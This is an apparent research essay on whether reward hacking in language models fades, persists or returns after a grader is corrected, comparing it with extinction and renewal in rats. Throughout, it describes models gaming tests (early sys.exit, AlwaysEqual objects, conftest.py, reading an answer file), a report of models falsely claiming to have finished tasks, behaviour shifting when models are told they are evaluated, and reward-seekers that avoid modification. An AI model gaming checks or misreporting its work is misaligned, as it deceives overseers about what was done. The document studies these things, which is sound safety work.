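The original experiments with *Countdown-Code* tested several ways of suppressing an exploit in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers finetuned the model on about 15,600 example solutions, about 1.2% of which were cheats. The model hardly ever cheated at first, but it learned to cheat within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. By the final evaluation, it was cheating on 96% of problems.

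Starting again from the finetuned model, the researchers tried three changes to the reinforcement learning:

- They reduced the reward for a detected hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25.
- They added an instruction not to alter the tests, in a mild and a strict version.
- They told the model about the loophole during training and left this out when testing it, a method known as inoculation prompting.

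In a separate run, they removed the cheating examples before finetuning the original model, then gave it the same reinforcement learning as before.

All four changes kept hacking below 20%. The instructions not to cheat suppressed hacking sooner than the penalties did, and larger penalties worked faster than smaller ones. But the strict instruction reduced correct solutions to zero, and the mild one left them at about 40%. With penalties, the share of correct solutions recovered and kept improving. Removing the cheating examples gave the best result, with hacking near zero throughout and about 78% of solutions correct.

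These results are better evidence about preventing an exploit than about extinguishing one. The researchers made each change before the model had learned to cheat regularly, so there was no entrenched habit to fade. The penalties also left cheating with a positive reward. Even at 0.25, a hack scores better than a failed honest attempt, so by the two-action arithmetic it still has the higher expected reward on any problem the model solves less than a quarter of the time. Shang and colleagues prove that a policy gradient can stall for an arbitrarily long time around an output with a middling reward if the best output is much less likely. A mild penalty on an exploit that is already dominant could create that situation.

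The unpenalised model gives some idea of how quickly a late correction might work. It hacked 85% of the time when its answers were sampled at temperature 1 instead of by always taking the most likely next word. At that rate, about 73% of groups of eight, the size used in this training, would contain at least one answer that wasn't a hack, and the equation predicts that the hacking rate would fall to 50% in only about 9 units. Extinction might then be fairly quick even for a model that appears to cheat consistently. This assumes that some of the other 15% of answers are correct, which is uncertain because the model's honest performance had collapsed by then. The 85% is also an average over problems, and the model may cheat almost every time on some of them.

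Inoculation prompting shows how much a measured rate of cheating can depend on the prompt. The model cheated nearly 100% of the time when the prompt described the loophole, and hardly at all when the researchers removed the description. A drop like this involves no extinction, so developers who change the prompt and the grader together could easily mistake the effect of one change for the effect of the other.

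### Honest answers that still consider the exploit

The two-action equation treats all honest answers as the same, but a model may consider exiting early, decide against it and solve the exercise properly. That answer earns full reward under the strict grader, so a policy gradient reinforces the thought about exiting early along with the solution.

Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025), in *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels*, tested whether training on honest answers can increase cheating. They gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems with visible test cases, one of which was wrong, so a program could pass them all only by treating that case specially. A system prompt urged the model to pass the tests even if this meant special-casing, and it did so in 28% of its answers. The researchers kept only honest answers, 146 in all, and finetuned the model on them without the system prompt.

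On new problems of the same type, this model cheated significantly more than before. A model finetuned on honest answers with the system prompt left in place cheated less. The reasoning before the answers seems to partly explain the difference. About half of the reasoning traces mentioned the test cases, and 32% included a stated intention to pass them. With the system prompt removed, the finetuned model learned to reason this way without being told to.

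The study used supervised finetuning, which trains a model to reproduce given text, rather than reinforcement learning. Nobody had previously rewarded the model for cheating, so it had no reinforced exploit to unlearn. The researchers say their mechanism is almost certainly not why today's leading models hack rewards. They confirmed the effect only on these coding problems and a multiple-choice version of them.

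The results for other models are more relevant to a correction. The same training data increased cheating in GPT-4o but reduced it in GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which cheated often to begin with. A commenter on the post had suggested that this might happen because a model that already considers cheating learns little from reasoning about it, so the honest endings have a larger effect. If so, an entrenched exploit would still fade under a corrected reward. It might fade more slowly than the equation predicts, though, because in all of these models the original training data led to more cheating than the version that kept the system prompt.

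Turner reads the study as support for his view that reward strengthens whatever computations led to it. Another commenter pointed out that this involves two claims. The first is that training on written reasoning makes that reasoning more likely, which is clearly true. The second is that training strengthens the internal computation that originally produced an answer. This is less certain, because the update favours whichever change most easily makes the text more likely. The experiment mainly supports the first claim, which is enough to expect that the model in the coding example could keep writing about early exits well after it has stopped using them.

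### Exploits that paid only some of the time

Animals usually take longer to give up a response if it earned a reward only some of the time. A model whose exploit worked on half of its attempts before the correction might also take longer to give it up.

The two-action equation doesn't reproduce this effect. The speed of extinction depends only on the current p and D, and the policy holds no other information about how reliable the exploit used to be. If anything, the equation predicts the opposite, because an exploit that is rewarded half as often becomes more likely half as fast while the flaw lasts. Suppose two models start at p = 0.5 and train for 108 units under the flawed grader, which gives honest work no reward. The model whose exploit is always rewarded reaches 0.99, while the one whose exploit is rewarded half the time reaches about 0.98. After the correction, the second model returns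 to 0.5 in half the time the first takes.

A model that reasons about whether the rules have changed would show the effect seen in animals. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues give the belief of an ideal player after k failures as

π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν)f^k)

Here ν is the prior probability that the rule has changed, and f is the chance that the familiar action fails when the rule hasn't changed. With ν at 0.05, the player should switch after one failure if the action always used to work, after two if it worked 80% of the time, and after four if it worked half the time. The number rises because a failure is weaker evidence of a change when the action was already less reliable.

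Slower extinction of the exploit after unreliable reward would count against the simplest version of the heuristic account. It wouldn't show that the model seeks reward, because training on an unreliable exploit can also reinforce a habit of trying again after a failure. Both explanations require the model to see its failures, for instance in test output during a long task. If a model submits one program and never learns its score, any slowness in extinction must have another cause, such as how rarely the model still tries honest work.

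## What survives correction: relapse and behaviour tied to context

A rat that has learned to press a lever for food gradually stops pressing when the food stops coming. According to *The computational nature of memory modification*, researchers widely accept that this decline, called extinction, does not mean the rat has unlearned the connection between pressing and food. The Rescorla-Wagner model, a classic theory of how animals learn that a signal predicts food, treats extinction as unlearning. The two-action equation has the same limitation because it describes the exploit by a single number, so nothing of the habit remains in the equation once that number has fallen.

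### How extinguished behaviour returns

Bouton, Westbrook and colleagues, in *Contextual and Temporal Modulation of Extinction*, name four effects which suggest that extinction depends on context:

- renewal, where the behaviour returns when the animal leaves the place in which extinction happened;
- spontaneous recovery, where it returns after time has passed, without further training;
- reinstatement, where it returns after the animal gets the reward again for free;
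- rapid reacquisition, where the behaviour starts to earn reward again and the animal relearns it, usually much faster than it did the first time.

*Renewal after the extinction of free operant behavior* (Bouton, Todd and colleagues, 2011) demonstrated renewal with 32 rats and two sets of chambers that differed in smell, wall pattern and floor. The rats pressed a lever for food in one chamber (A) on five consecutive days. The food then stopped for four sessions, which half the rats spent in chamber A and half in a different chamber (B). Finally, each rat had a ten-minute test in each chamber, still without food.

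The rats that had stopped pressing in B pressed more than ten times as often when they returned to A. The rats that had stopped pressing in A pressed 67% more in B, although they had never pressed a lever there. All 32 rats pressed more outside the chamber where extinction took place. The 67% increase is smaller but more informative. Because B had no history of rewarded pressing, the increase shows that leaving the extinction chamber was enough to make the rats press more.

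In another experiment, the researchers gave some rats 12 extinction sessions in A instead of 4. These rats pressed less overall, but moving to B still increased their pressing, and the increase was not detectably smaller than after 4 sessions. Bouton proposes that extinction leaves the old lesson in place and adds a new one, which suppresses the behaviour mainly in the context where the animal learned the new lesson.

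### Counterparts in a neural network

Renewal has the clearest counterpart in language models. A model's prompt plays a role similar to that of a physical place, so an exploit that has disappeared from one kind of prompt could reappear in another.

Rapid reacquisition is also plausible. If developers accidentally restored the flawed grader, the exploit could return faster than it first developed, simply because it was still more common after the correction than it was originally.

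Reinstatement is harder to reproduce because it requires a reward that doesn't depend on what the animal does, and GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every answer gets the same reward. The nearest equivalent might be a prompt that includes a record of the exploit earning a high score, but this would affect the model as text, not as reward.

Spontaneous recovery has no direct counterpart in a frozen model, because its parameters stay the same and the same prompt produces the same distribution of answers a year later. However, Bouton (2021), in *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior*, counts time among the cues that can make up a context, and a model might detect a later date in its prompt or a newer version of pytest. If the exploit returned then, the changed prompt would be the cause. Further training on other tasks could also undo part of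 a correction, but it would do so by changing the parameters.

### How an exploit survives where training didn't reach

Suppose the coding model exits early 99% of the time on both short contest exercises and long tasks modifying an existing program. The developers install the strict grader for both but continue training only on the contest exercises, where early exits fall to 1%. The early-exit rate on the long tasks then depends on how much the training on contest exercises changes the model's behaviour there.

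A linear model shows how this might work. Describe each situation x by a list of features φ(x), and let the log-odds of the exploit be

z(x) = w · φ(x)

where w contains the parameters. A policy-gradient update on a contest exercise c changes w by a multiple of φ(c). The log-odds on a long task l therefore change by k times as much as those on c, where

k = (φ(l) · φ(c)) / (φ(c) · φ(c))

The number k measures how much the two situations resemble each other in the features the model uses. If their feature vectors have equal magnitude, k is 1 for identical situations and 0 for situations with no features in common. On the contest exercises, the log-odds fall by about 9.2, from 4.6 to −4.6.

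| Resemblance (k) | Early exits on the long tasks after the correction |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 0.9 | 2.5% |
| 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.25 | 91% |
| 0 | 99% |

More training on the contest exercises wouldn't help much. With k at 0.5, the rate of early exits on those exercises would have to fall to about one in a million before the rate on the long tasks fell to 1%. According to the extinction equation, both rates would almost stop falling long before that. Tripling the rats' extinction sessions was similarly ineffective, though perhaps for a different reason.

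The linear model can't explain all the results with rats. In that model, if the flawed training and the correction used the same exercises, the correction would reverse the original change in every situation, and the exploit wouldn't return anywhere. But some rats pressed more in a chamber where they had never pressed before. For a language model to do something similar, the correction would have to depend on narrower features than the original habit.

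In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found this kind of residue in a model trained on examples rather than with a reward. They studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. They finetuned GPT-4o on examples of insecure code, then on 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. Harmful answers to standard test questions almost disappeared. When the researchers added an instruction to format the answer as a Python string, the model answered the same questions harmfully 0.41% of the time, about ten times as often as without the instruction.

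That remaining effect is small, but it was much larger when the researchers mixed the two kinds of data in one training run. A model trained on 90% insecure code and 10% conversations gave harmful answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25% of the time with the Python formatting. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different amounts of data. Still, the mixture resembles a common kind of partial correction, in which developers repair the grader for some tasks but exploiting the flaw still earns reward on others. With each new batch, the model then learns to tell the tasks where the grader is repaired from those where it isn't.

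### Chat and agentic tasks after safety training

The best-known example of residue after reward hacking comes from Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., November 2025), a study of models that learned to hack in the company's own coding environments. One of the hacks was the early exit described in the coding example. The models also began to misbehave in tests unrelated to coding exercises.

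The researchers then applied safety training based on human feedback, using prompts that resembled ordinary chat. Dubiński and colleagues write that misalignment fell to zero on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of the earlier misalignment remained on agentic tests, where a model uses tools to carry out a task over many steps.

One would expect this split if corrective training affects behaviour in some situations and not others. However, the 70% is the highest figure from several tests, and it measures general misbehaviour, such as deception, rather than how often the models still exited early. The safety training also didn't involve repairing the coding grader. The study is therefore good evidence that corrective training can fail to carry over from chat to agentic work, but only indirect evidence about how long a particular exploit would persist in agentic work.

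Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute partly replicated the study with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They trained two Olmo 3 models and two GPT-OSS models on programming problems with the same three kinds of hack available. All four learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks and asked the models not to use them. When the researchers instead taught the models about the hacks through invented documents, only the Olmo models learned to use them.

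Misalignment was much less consistent. The most misaligned of the models taught through documents scored 65% on one of four tests, Frame Colleague, and between 2.5% and 5.5% on each of the other three. A comparison model that went through the same training without any working hacks also became slightly more misaligned.

The replication had no safety training after the reinforcement learning, so it can't confirm the split between chat and agentic tasks. But it shows that a model's behaviour can differ greatly between tests before any correction. A difference found after correction may therefore have existed before it, so the comparison with earlier misalignment in Anthropic's study is useful.

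Golechha and colleagues suggest that their models may have memorised the three hacks, and that training on a greater variety might lead a model to learn a general disposition to seek reward. They didn't test this, but if it is true, the diversity of the original exploits would affect how far a correction generalises. Yudelson and Ivanov did train on many kinds of exploit, and their models still seemed to have learned mostly a set of tricks.

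In some of the institute's long runs, the model learned to hack, its reward collapsed almost to zero, and it then learned to hack again more robustly. The hacks could earn reward throughout, so no correction had extinguished them, although the pattern resembles reacquisition. The researchers don't know what caused the collapse and suggest it may be a quirk of the training.

### Repeated hacking in one conversation

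Behaviour can also persist because of what is already in the prompt. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026), language models played Wordle, a word-guessing game, with access to a small set of files, one of which contained the answer. Each model played 20 sessions of ten games, and the record of earlier games stayed in its context throughout each session.

GPT-5-Codex, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all read the answer file in some sessions, often only after several games. Once a model had read the file, it almost always did so again in later games. Qwen3.6-Plus and Kimi K2.5 never read it in this set-up.

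The model was not trained during these sessions, so its parameters were the same in the tenth game as in the first. A language model's answer also depends on the text in its context. After the first hack, the context contained the location of the answer file and an example of using it, and both could make another hack more likely. In a new session without that record, the model would return to its original rate of hacking.

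Roth and colleagues call hacking "addictive" and take the repetition as a sign that the models exploited the file deliberately. Deliberate use seems likely, but the result isn't enough to show that hacking is addictive. If a model had a 10% chance of finding the file in each of ten games and always used it from then on, it would hack in an average of 41% of all games and in 100% of those after its first hack. Knowing where the file is could produce this difference even if the first hack made the model no more willing to cheat.

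Repetition of this kind could make a correction look more successful than it is. Suppose that after training on the strict grader, the coding model exits early on 1% of exercises if it has not yet done so in the conversation, but on 95% once it has. In a conversation with 50 exercises, it would exit early on an average of about 21% of them. A test that used a new conversation for each exercise would show a rate of only 1%. Corrective training on separate exercises would not address the problem either, because the model would never see a record of its own exploits.

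Either account can explain the repetition. A reward-seeker could treat the earlier success as evidence that the exploit still works. A model that doesn't seek reward could repeat the hack because language models tend to continue patterns in their context.

### Why a reward-seeker's behaviour also depends on context

An exploit that disappears in one setting and persists in another could come from habit or from reward-seeking, since a reward-seeker should also vary its behaviour depending on which grader it believes is in use. Where it believes nobody is grading, neither an early exit nor honest work offers any reward, so its behaviour would depend on something else, such as its remaining habits or its default level of effort.

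This could explain the split in Anthropic's study. A reward-seeker might believe that people judge its chat answers and dislike bad behaviour, while automatic tests score its agentic work only on the result. Safety training on chat prompts would confirm its belief about chat but not change its belief about agentic work. The model would then behave well in chat and badly in agentic work, just as it would if the training had suppressed a habit only in chat.

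Golechha and colleagues found some evidence that a model's beliefs about being tested affect its behaviour. They added 24 opening phrases to the prompts of an Olmo-32B model that had learned to hack. Telling the model that it was being evaluated reduced misalignment more than telling it to act ethically. In one test, their grader rated as aligned every answer in which the model explicitly reasoned about being tested. But the differences and samples were small, and the researchers aren't confident in the effect. A model could also have learned to behave well around words like "evaluation" without expecting any reward for it.

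### Resemblance or belief

The two accounts differ on which features of a situation control the exploit. If the exploit is a reinforced heuristic, it should be most common in situations that resemble those where it was rewarded and differ from those the correction covered. If the model is a reward-seeker, its use of the exploit should depend on its beliefs about whether and how a grader will score its work.

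Research on animals gives some reason to expect habits to persist in situations that resemble the one where they were learned. Bouton reviews experiments in which heavily trained rats kept pressing a lever in the training chamber even after researchers had given them an aversion to the food. In a different chamber, the aversion did reduce their pressing. In rats with less training, the aversion reduced pressing in every chamber. Bouton concludes that habits are more tied to context than goal-directed actions are. Language models don't have a rat's brain circuits, so this is at most a reason to look for the same pattern in models.

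Dubiński and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 on a set of examples that included answers matching Hitler's biography. During training, they added the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", hoping the model would connect the persona only with that instruction. They asked the trained models for their name, using the answer format from the Hitler examples. The models nearly always answered "Hitler" with the instruction and almost never did without it. But they also gave this answer at a substantial rate when told "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which shares most of the training instruction's wording but means the opposite.

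A model acting on what the instruction meant should have avoided the persona, so the result suggests that shared wording can trigger learned behaviour even in an instruction with the opposite meaning. The result may not apply fully to reinforcement learning, which trains a model on its own answers, because these models learned from answers they hadn't written. In a separate experiment, GPT-4.1 learned from examples it had written to give false answers to trivia questions. The exact training instruction still led to harmful answers, but instructions with similar or opposite meanings did not.

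Resemblance and belief can lead to opposite predictions. Suppose the coding model has finished its corrective training and receives two new tasks. An honest attempt has a 30% chance of passing each one.

The first task is a contest exercise in an old format that the correction didn't cover, with the familiar pytest file attached. But the model has read the new grading script and believes an early exit has only a 2% chance of passing. The second task is to write a shell script that tidies up a database. It looks nothing like the training exercises and has no pytest file. The model has read that the grader checks only whether the script ends with the success code, and believes a script that exits immediately has a 90% chance of passing. Its honest attempts usually crash on the messy data.

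On the heuristic account, if the contest exercise's resemblance to the corrected exercises is 0.25, the linear model predicts that the habit would still produce an early exit 91% of the time. If the habit never extended to database scripts, the trained model would almost always try to do that task honestly. A reward-seeker would instead work honestly on the contest exercise, because a 30% chance of reward is better than 2%, and exit immediately on the database task, because 90% is better than 30%.

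| Task | Reinforced heuristic | Reward-seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Looks familiar, but the model expects the exploit to fail | Exits early | Works honestly |
| Looks unfamiliar, but the model expects the exploit to pass | Works honestly | Exits early |

Ordinary evaluations rarely separate a task's resemblance to training tasks from the model's beliefs about the grader, because a model can base those beliefs on the resemblance. If it hadn't read the grading script, a reward-seeker could reasonably have taken the familiar pytest file as evidence that the old grader was still in use. It would then have exited early on the contest exercise, as a model with the habit would. We can tell the two apart in this example only because we know what the model believes about each grader.

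A habit can respond to specific wording as well as to the general appearance of a task. If the flawed training included many descriptions of exit codes, the words "success code" in the database task alone might trigger an early exit. Unfamiliar wording would make this less likely, as long as the model still understood it.

The form of a returning exploit may also help show whether it comes from a reinforced heuristic or from reward-seeking. In one experiment in *Renewal of spatial response distributions in rats*, rats could press any of several levers, but only the middle one produced food. When the rats returned to the training chamber after extinction, they briefly spread their presses across the levers much as they had during training. A reinforced heuristic should likewise bring back the old exploit in its old form, even where a better one is available. A reward-seeker that predicted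 a task was still exploitable would use whichever exploit it expected to earn the most reward. An early exit from such a model would therefore be surprising if it had learned that early exits fail and memorised answers pass.

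## A reward switched during training, and why both accounts can explain the result

In June 2026, Beigi and colleagues published the closest existing experiment to the correction in the coding example. They trained a model on a flawed grader until it hacked often, copied it, and continued training the copies under different rewards. They never told the model that its reward had changed, so the experiment shows the effect of further training on a new grader, but not how a model responds to being told about one.

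### One model, six rewards

The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on about 3,200 programming-contest problems. The reward was the share of tests a program passed in an incomplete pytest harness with three flaws. A program could return an object that compares equal to anything (the AlwaysEqual exploit), exit early with Python's sys.exit, or supply a conftest.py file, which pytest loads before it runs the tests. A complete harness measured whether the programs worked, but its results did not affect the reward. A program counted as a hack if it scored at least 0.8 on the flawed harness and below 0.1 on the complete one.

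Hacking took a long time to become common. The hack rate first held at 25% or more at about step 164. At about step 180, when the rate had reached roughly 40%, the researchers made the copies and gave each a different reward.

| Reward after step 180 | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Only AlwaysEqual still works | AlwaysEqual hacks make up 61% of answers after 60 steps |
| Only conftest.py still works | conftest.py hacks make up 54% |
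| Only sys.exit still works | sys.exit hacks make up 49% |
| All three flaws closed | The model can still explain the exploits when asked |
| A random number between 0 and 1 | Hacks at 4% to 7%, and the ability to explain exploits fades |
| The correct reward, from the complete harness | Hacks fall to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%, but the model can still explain the exploits |

Another copy trained on the correct reward for 80 steps and then went back to the flawed grader. Its hack rate returned to a sustained 25% in 22 steps, about 7.5 times as fast as the first time.

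### What each branch says about motive

In the three branches that each had one open flaw, the exploit that still worked accounted for 85% to 91% of all hacks. A reward-seeker would move to the open flaw. If the model was already using all three exploits at step 180, selection alone, acting on three separate habits, would produce the same result.

Beigi and colleagues also asked the model questions about each exploit during training. Its explanations of the open exploit improved 12 to 17 steps before it began using that exploit more. This looks like a change of belief followed by a change of behaviour, but the training updates could also produce this order without one. The model never saw a score for the programs it submitted, so it could learn which flaw remained only through those updates. They could strengthen reasoning about the open exploit before the exploit became common, since explaining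 a finished hack is easier than deciding to write one.

The branch with all three flaws closed could have been the most useful for detecting a search for new exploits, because its harness was still incomplete and may have left other ways to pass without solving the problem. Beigi and colleagues focus on whether the model could still explain the old exploits, and they don't describe any attempts at new ones.

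The random reward was, on average, the same for hacking and honest work, so the two-action equation predicts no drift in either direction. Yet the hack rate ended far below the 40% at which the branch began. A penalty for moving away from the original model could have pulled the model back towards honest programs, or noisy updates could have damaged its ability to write working exploits. Either effect might also have been present under the correct reward, in which case the correction doesn't explain all of the fall to 3%.

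That fall is unlikely to have been a spontaneous dip like the one in *From Rebound to Remedy*, where hacking declined and returned under an unchanged reward. In Beigi and colleagues' original run, which used the flawed grader throughout, hacking kept rising. But both accounts predict a quick decline from 40%, since the exploit was not yet entrenched.

### Knowing about an exploit and using it

To measure what the model understood, the researchers showed it a problem with a finished program and asked whether the program solved the problem, whether a limited evaluator would accept it, and whether it had a concrete way of passing while failing the task. Two other language models scored each answer from 0 to 5. The summary score is the share of a fixed set of hacks on which all three answers scored at least 4.

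This score was about 74% when the researchers copied the model. Under the correct reward, hacking nearly disappeared, but the score stayed above 70%. Only the random reward brought it back to about 15%, the level of an honest model. Beigi and colleagues conclude that the correct reward suppresses the use of an exploit without removing the capability.

That conclusion seems right, but it concerns the model's capability and doesn't establish its motive. The correct reward never graded the model's answers to these questions, so neither account gives a reason to expect the knowledge to disappear. The questions also suggest part of the exploit by mentioning a limited evaluator and asking about a possible mismatch. An honest model's low score shows that the wording alone isn't enough to produce a high score, but a model that recognises an exploit when asked may not think of it unprompted.

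The instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B also showed a gap between knowledge and use. It had the highest score of the smaller models, 82%, but hacked less than the other instruction-tuned models. Højmark and colleagues warn that training against a reward-seeker's misbehaviour may change only its beliefs about what is rewarded in particular settings, and not its preferences. That would produce the result seen in the correct-reward branch, but so would training that weakened a habit without removing the know-how.

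The model's reasoning is evidence against the simplest heuristic, which involves no understanding of what the tests are for. At step 40, the model treated the fixed set of hacks as correct solutions in its reasoning 82% of the time. By step 200 this had fallen to 14%, and in 74% of cases the model acknowledged in its reasoning that the output was wrong. In one example from step 140, it noted that AlwaysEqual didn't sort the list, then wrote, "The tests will still accept it, so I'll submit." Such a sentence could express an aim or just be part of a reinforced routine.

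Beigi and colleagues then looked for the same knowledge in the model's internal activations. For each of the three questions, they extracted a direction by comparing cases with high and low scores, much as *From Rebound to Remedy* did for "shortcut". Removing all three directions while the model worked lowered its hack rate by 26 percentage points. Its accuracy on coding problems without an evaluator fell only from 61% to 59%, whereas removing a direction for coding success lowered it to 44%.

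So the model's hacking depends partly on internal states that also carry information about correctness, acceptance and exploits. A reward-seeker would need such states to choose an exploit, but a model with a habit might also need them to produce a hack that works. Removing the directions also reduced the number of programs that passed the flawed tests by solving part of the problem, and it increased ordinary failures. It is therefore hard to tell whether the intervention removed a motive or some of the skill needed to satisfy tests.

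### Relearning from 3 per cent

The fast return of hacking is the most striking result, and it is easy to read as the reawakening of a hidden aim. The extinction equation gives a simpler possibility. It also works in reverse: if the exploit earns D more than honest work under the flawed grader, the time it takes to grow from probability p_a to p_b is

T = [F(o_b) − F(o_a)] / (ηD), where F(o) = 2 ln(o) + o − 1/o and o = p / (1 − p)

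Growth from 3% to 25% takes about 34 units of 1/(ηD), and growth from nearly zero takes far longer. For the first climb to take 7.5 times as long as the second, the model's hack rate would have had to start at about 0.4%. With GRPO's division by the standard deviation, F(o) becomes 2(√o − 1/√o) and the required starting rate is about 0.09%.

| Hack rate before training | Predicted speed-up, plain policy gradient | Predicted speed-up, with GRPO's division |
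|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3.0 times | 2.0 times |
| 0.4% | 7.4 times | 3.3 times |
| 0.09% | 33 times | 7.4 times |
| 0.01% | 291 times | 23 times |

Beigi and colleagues don't state the untrained model's hack rate, so nobody can yet say which row applies. Both required rates seem possible. Contest programs sometimes call sys.exit for ordinary reasons, so the model may have produced that exploit by chance fairly often, but it would rarely have written an AlwaysEqual object by accident. If the true rate was below 0.09%, either version of the equation predicts an even larger speed-up than the one observed. If it was above 0.4%, something else must have contributed to the speed-up.

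Rates this low are hard to measure. EleutherAI tried to estimate them by finetuning a copy of a model on exploits and using the copy's reasoning to prompt the original, but early in training this underestimated the absolute rates by orders of magnitude. Counting hacks directly might be enough here. If the untrained model wrote one program for each of the 3,200 training problems, about 13 should be hacks at a rate of 0.4%, and about 3 at 0.09%.

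The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- **The exploit's advantage is the same both times.** By the end of the correct-reward phase, nearly half the model's programs passed both harnesses. Better honest work leaves less to gain from hacking, so relearning should have been slower than the equation implies. This would leave more of the speed-up to explain.
- **An attempted exploit always works.** A model new to hacking may write many exploits that fail. One that has practised would waste fewer attempts, and would therefore relearn faster without any aim at reward.
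- **Every counted hack is a real exploit.** In the branches with one open flaw, between 5% and 11% of all answers counted as hacks without using that flaw. Some may have been honest programs that passed the weak tests by luck. If only a third of the 3% under the correct reward were real exploits, the required starting rates would fall to about 0.13% and 0.02%.

The equation also gets the shape of the original curve wrong. At the speed these figures imply, hacking should have risen from 25% to 40% in about two to four steps, but it took about 16. A real model trains on thousands of different problems, some of which it can solve honestly, so its average hack rate won't behave like a single probability. The figures are good enough to show that a large speed-up needs no special explanation, but not to measure how much of it comes from the head start.

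Comparing relearning with the forgetting just before it doesn't require the unknown starting rate. Under the correct reward, hacking fell from 40% to 6% in about 20 steps. With GRPO's division, that fall covers 6.6 units, and the later rise from 3% to 25% covers 8.7. At the same speed, relearning would take about 26 steps, and it took 22. The version without the division predicts about 35, which is further from the observed number. Relearning was fast compared with the original learning, but not especially fast compared with the forgetting.

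The reward-seeking account can also explain the result. Redwood Research expects reward-seeking models to need very little training on a new reward, since they mainly have to update their beliefs about what earns reward. Twenty-two steps might count as very little. But the quick return would be more informative if it had been much quicker than the equation predicts, or had also appeared on types of problem left out of the renewed training.

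### Why the training may not decide between them

The experiment used one kind of task and one harness, so narrow heuristics could do well in it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training tends to favour, points out that if there were only a few types of grader, a model could earn the maximum reward with a separate motive tailored to each. The model would do worse in a new environment, where it might know what would earn reward but have no habit of doing it. Training in such an environment would strengthen whatever more general motive the model already had.

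*Physics of RL* turns this argument into a toy model. In each environment, an attempt either includes reasoning about reward or relies on a local skill. Each approach has its own success rate, which improves with practice, and practice in one environment partly carries over to similar ones. Reward-seeking can become the dominant approach in a single environment if it starts with a higher success rate and the local skill improves slowly, or if it improves quickly enough to catch up. Adding environments favors reward-seeking when practice at it carries over well between them. In the simulations, reward-seeking became dominant from a lower starting probability when training was more varied.

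The model assumes that reward-seeking reasoning brings an advantage and transfers at least as well as local skills, but nobody has measured either in a real training run. It still suggests that Beigi and colleagues' results might not carry over to a model trained on thousands of kinds of task. The starting point also matters. *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes a rich-get-richer effect, in which the strategies a model happens to try early shape what it finally learns. It also treats the reasoning behind a behaviour as one of the things that reward does not determine. Two models could therefore go through the same flawed training and correction and show the same hack rates, but have different motives because they started differently.

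### Heuristics as broad as the grader

Training could reinforce a broader heuristic than "exit early when pytest is present", such as "find out what is checked and make the check succeed". After a correction, a model with this broader heuristic could read the strict grader's script and immediately stop exiting early. It could then notice the fixed list of inputs and return memorised answers. Judged by its exploits alone, it would look like a reward-seeker that had retargeted and begun a search.

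A reward-seeker and a model that satisfies whatever check it can see should behave differently when a visible check has no effect on reward. If the developers leave the old pytest file in place and explain that only a hidden grader counts, the reward-seeker should ignore the file, while the other model may still try to make pytest report success. In most training environments, visible checks do affect reward, so the two dispositions would rarely have led to different behaviour.

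Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a related disposition, seeking apparent success. Ryan Greenblatt wrote it in April 2026, based mostly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 on large tasks that are hard to check. The models often stopped early and claimed to have finished, and tended to skip the parts where a failure wouldn't be obvious. When he asked directly whether they had completed the full instructions, they typically admitted they had not.

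Greenblatt suspects that the models have a fairly general drive to appear successful, along with many narrower heuristics that may account for most of the behaviour. He doubts that they have one coherent goal. His evidence is informal and comes from demanding uses of the models, but the direct admissions fit his view, since a model devoted to appearances would have a reason to keep up the claim instead of making the admission.

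A model that wanted to appear successful would respond to a correction that changed what success looked like. If the strict grader printed "failed" after an early exit, the model would stop exiting early. If the developers kept the old test report, which still showed success, and quietly computed the reward elsewhere, the model would have less reason to stop, even after learning of the change. It would also move its shortcuts to the parts of its work that a reader was least likely to inspect. A patch could therefore remove one exploit and leave this tendency intact, even though the model never cared about the reward.

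### Mixed motives

Suppose habit and the expectation of reward each add to the log-odds that a model exits early, and the expectation of reward adds 3. If the model exits early 99% of the time, its log-odds are about 4.6. Once it is convinced that the reward has been corrected, the log-odds fall by 3 to 1.6, and it still exits early 83% of the time. If it had started at 80%, the same change would reduce the rate to 17%.

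So the same contribution from reward-seeking can produce a drop of 16 percentage points in one model and 63 in another. A small response to the news is weak evidence against reward-seeking when the exploit rate is near 100%, and a large response doesn't mean that the habit is absent. After the drop, further training should gradually reduce the remaining exploitation, as the extinction equation describes.

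A model can also have different motives on different exercises. If it reasons about the grader on hard exercises and follows habits on easy ones, it would respond to the news only on the hard ones. Its average response over all exercises would look the same as if both motives were present in every one.

Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* essay distinguishes a model that always acts as if it might be in training from one that gives reward less weight the more confident it is that it isn't being trained. After the reward is corrected, the first kind should avoid the old exploit wherever it thinks the new grader might apply. The second could avoid the exploit in training but fall back on habit in ordinary use, which would look like a leftover heuristic tied to particular contexts. But its other motives needn't be bad, and it might work more honestly once it stopped thinking about reward.

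### Instrumental seekers and other relatives

An instrumental reward-seeker would usually respond to a correction the same way a terminal one does. But if its goal is to avoid modification, it may also drop an exploit that still earns reward, because it takes the correction as a sign that the developers are now looking for cheats and will retrain any model they catch. A terminal seeker that cares only about the current episode would keep using that exploit.

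Alex Mallen, who wrote *Fitness-Seekers* for Redwood Research, argues that reward-seekers are one member of a larger family. Its members aim at doing well under whatever process selects AI behaviour, or at something closely tied to this, and Mallen thinks several are about as plausible as the classic reward-seeker. They differ in exactly what they want:

- **Reward on the episode.** This is the classic reward-seeker.
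- **Return on the action.** Each action aims at its own reinforcement, which depends on the rewards that come after it, with later ones usually counting for less.
- **Influence in deployment.** The influence-seeker wants its own patterns of thought to stay in use, even if this costs it reward.
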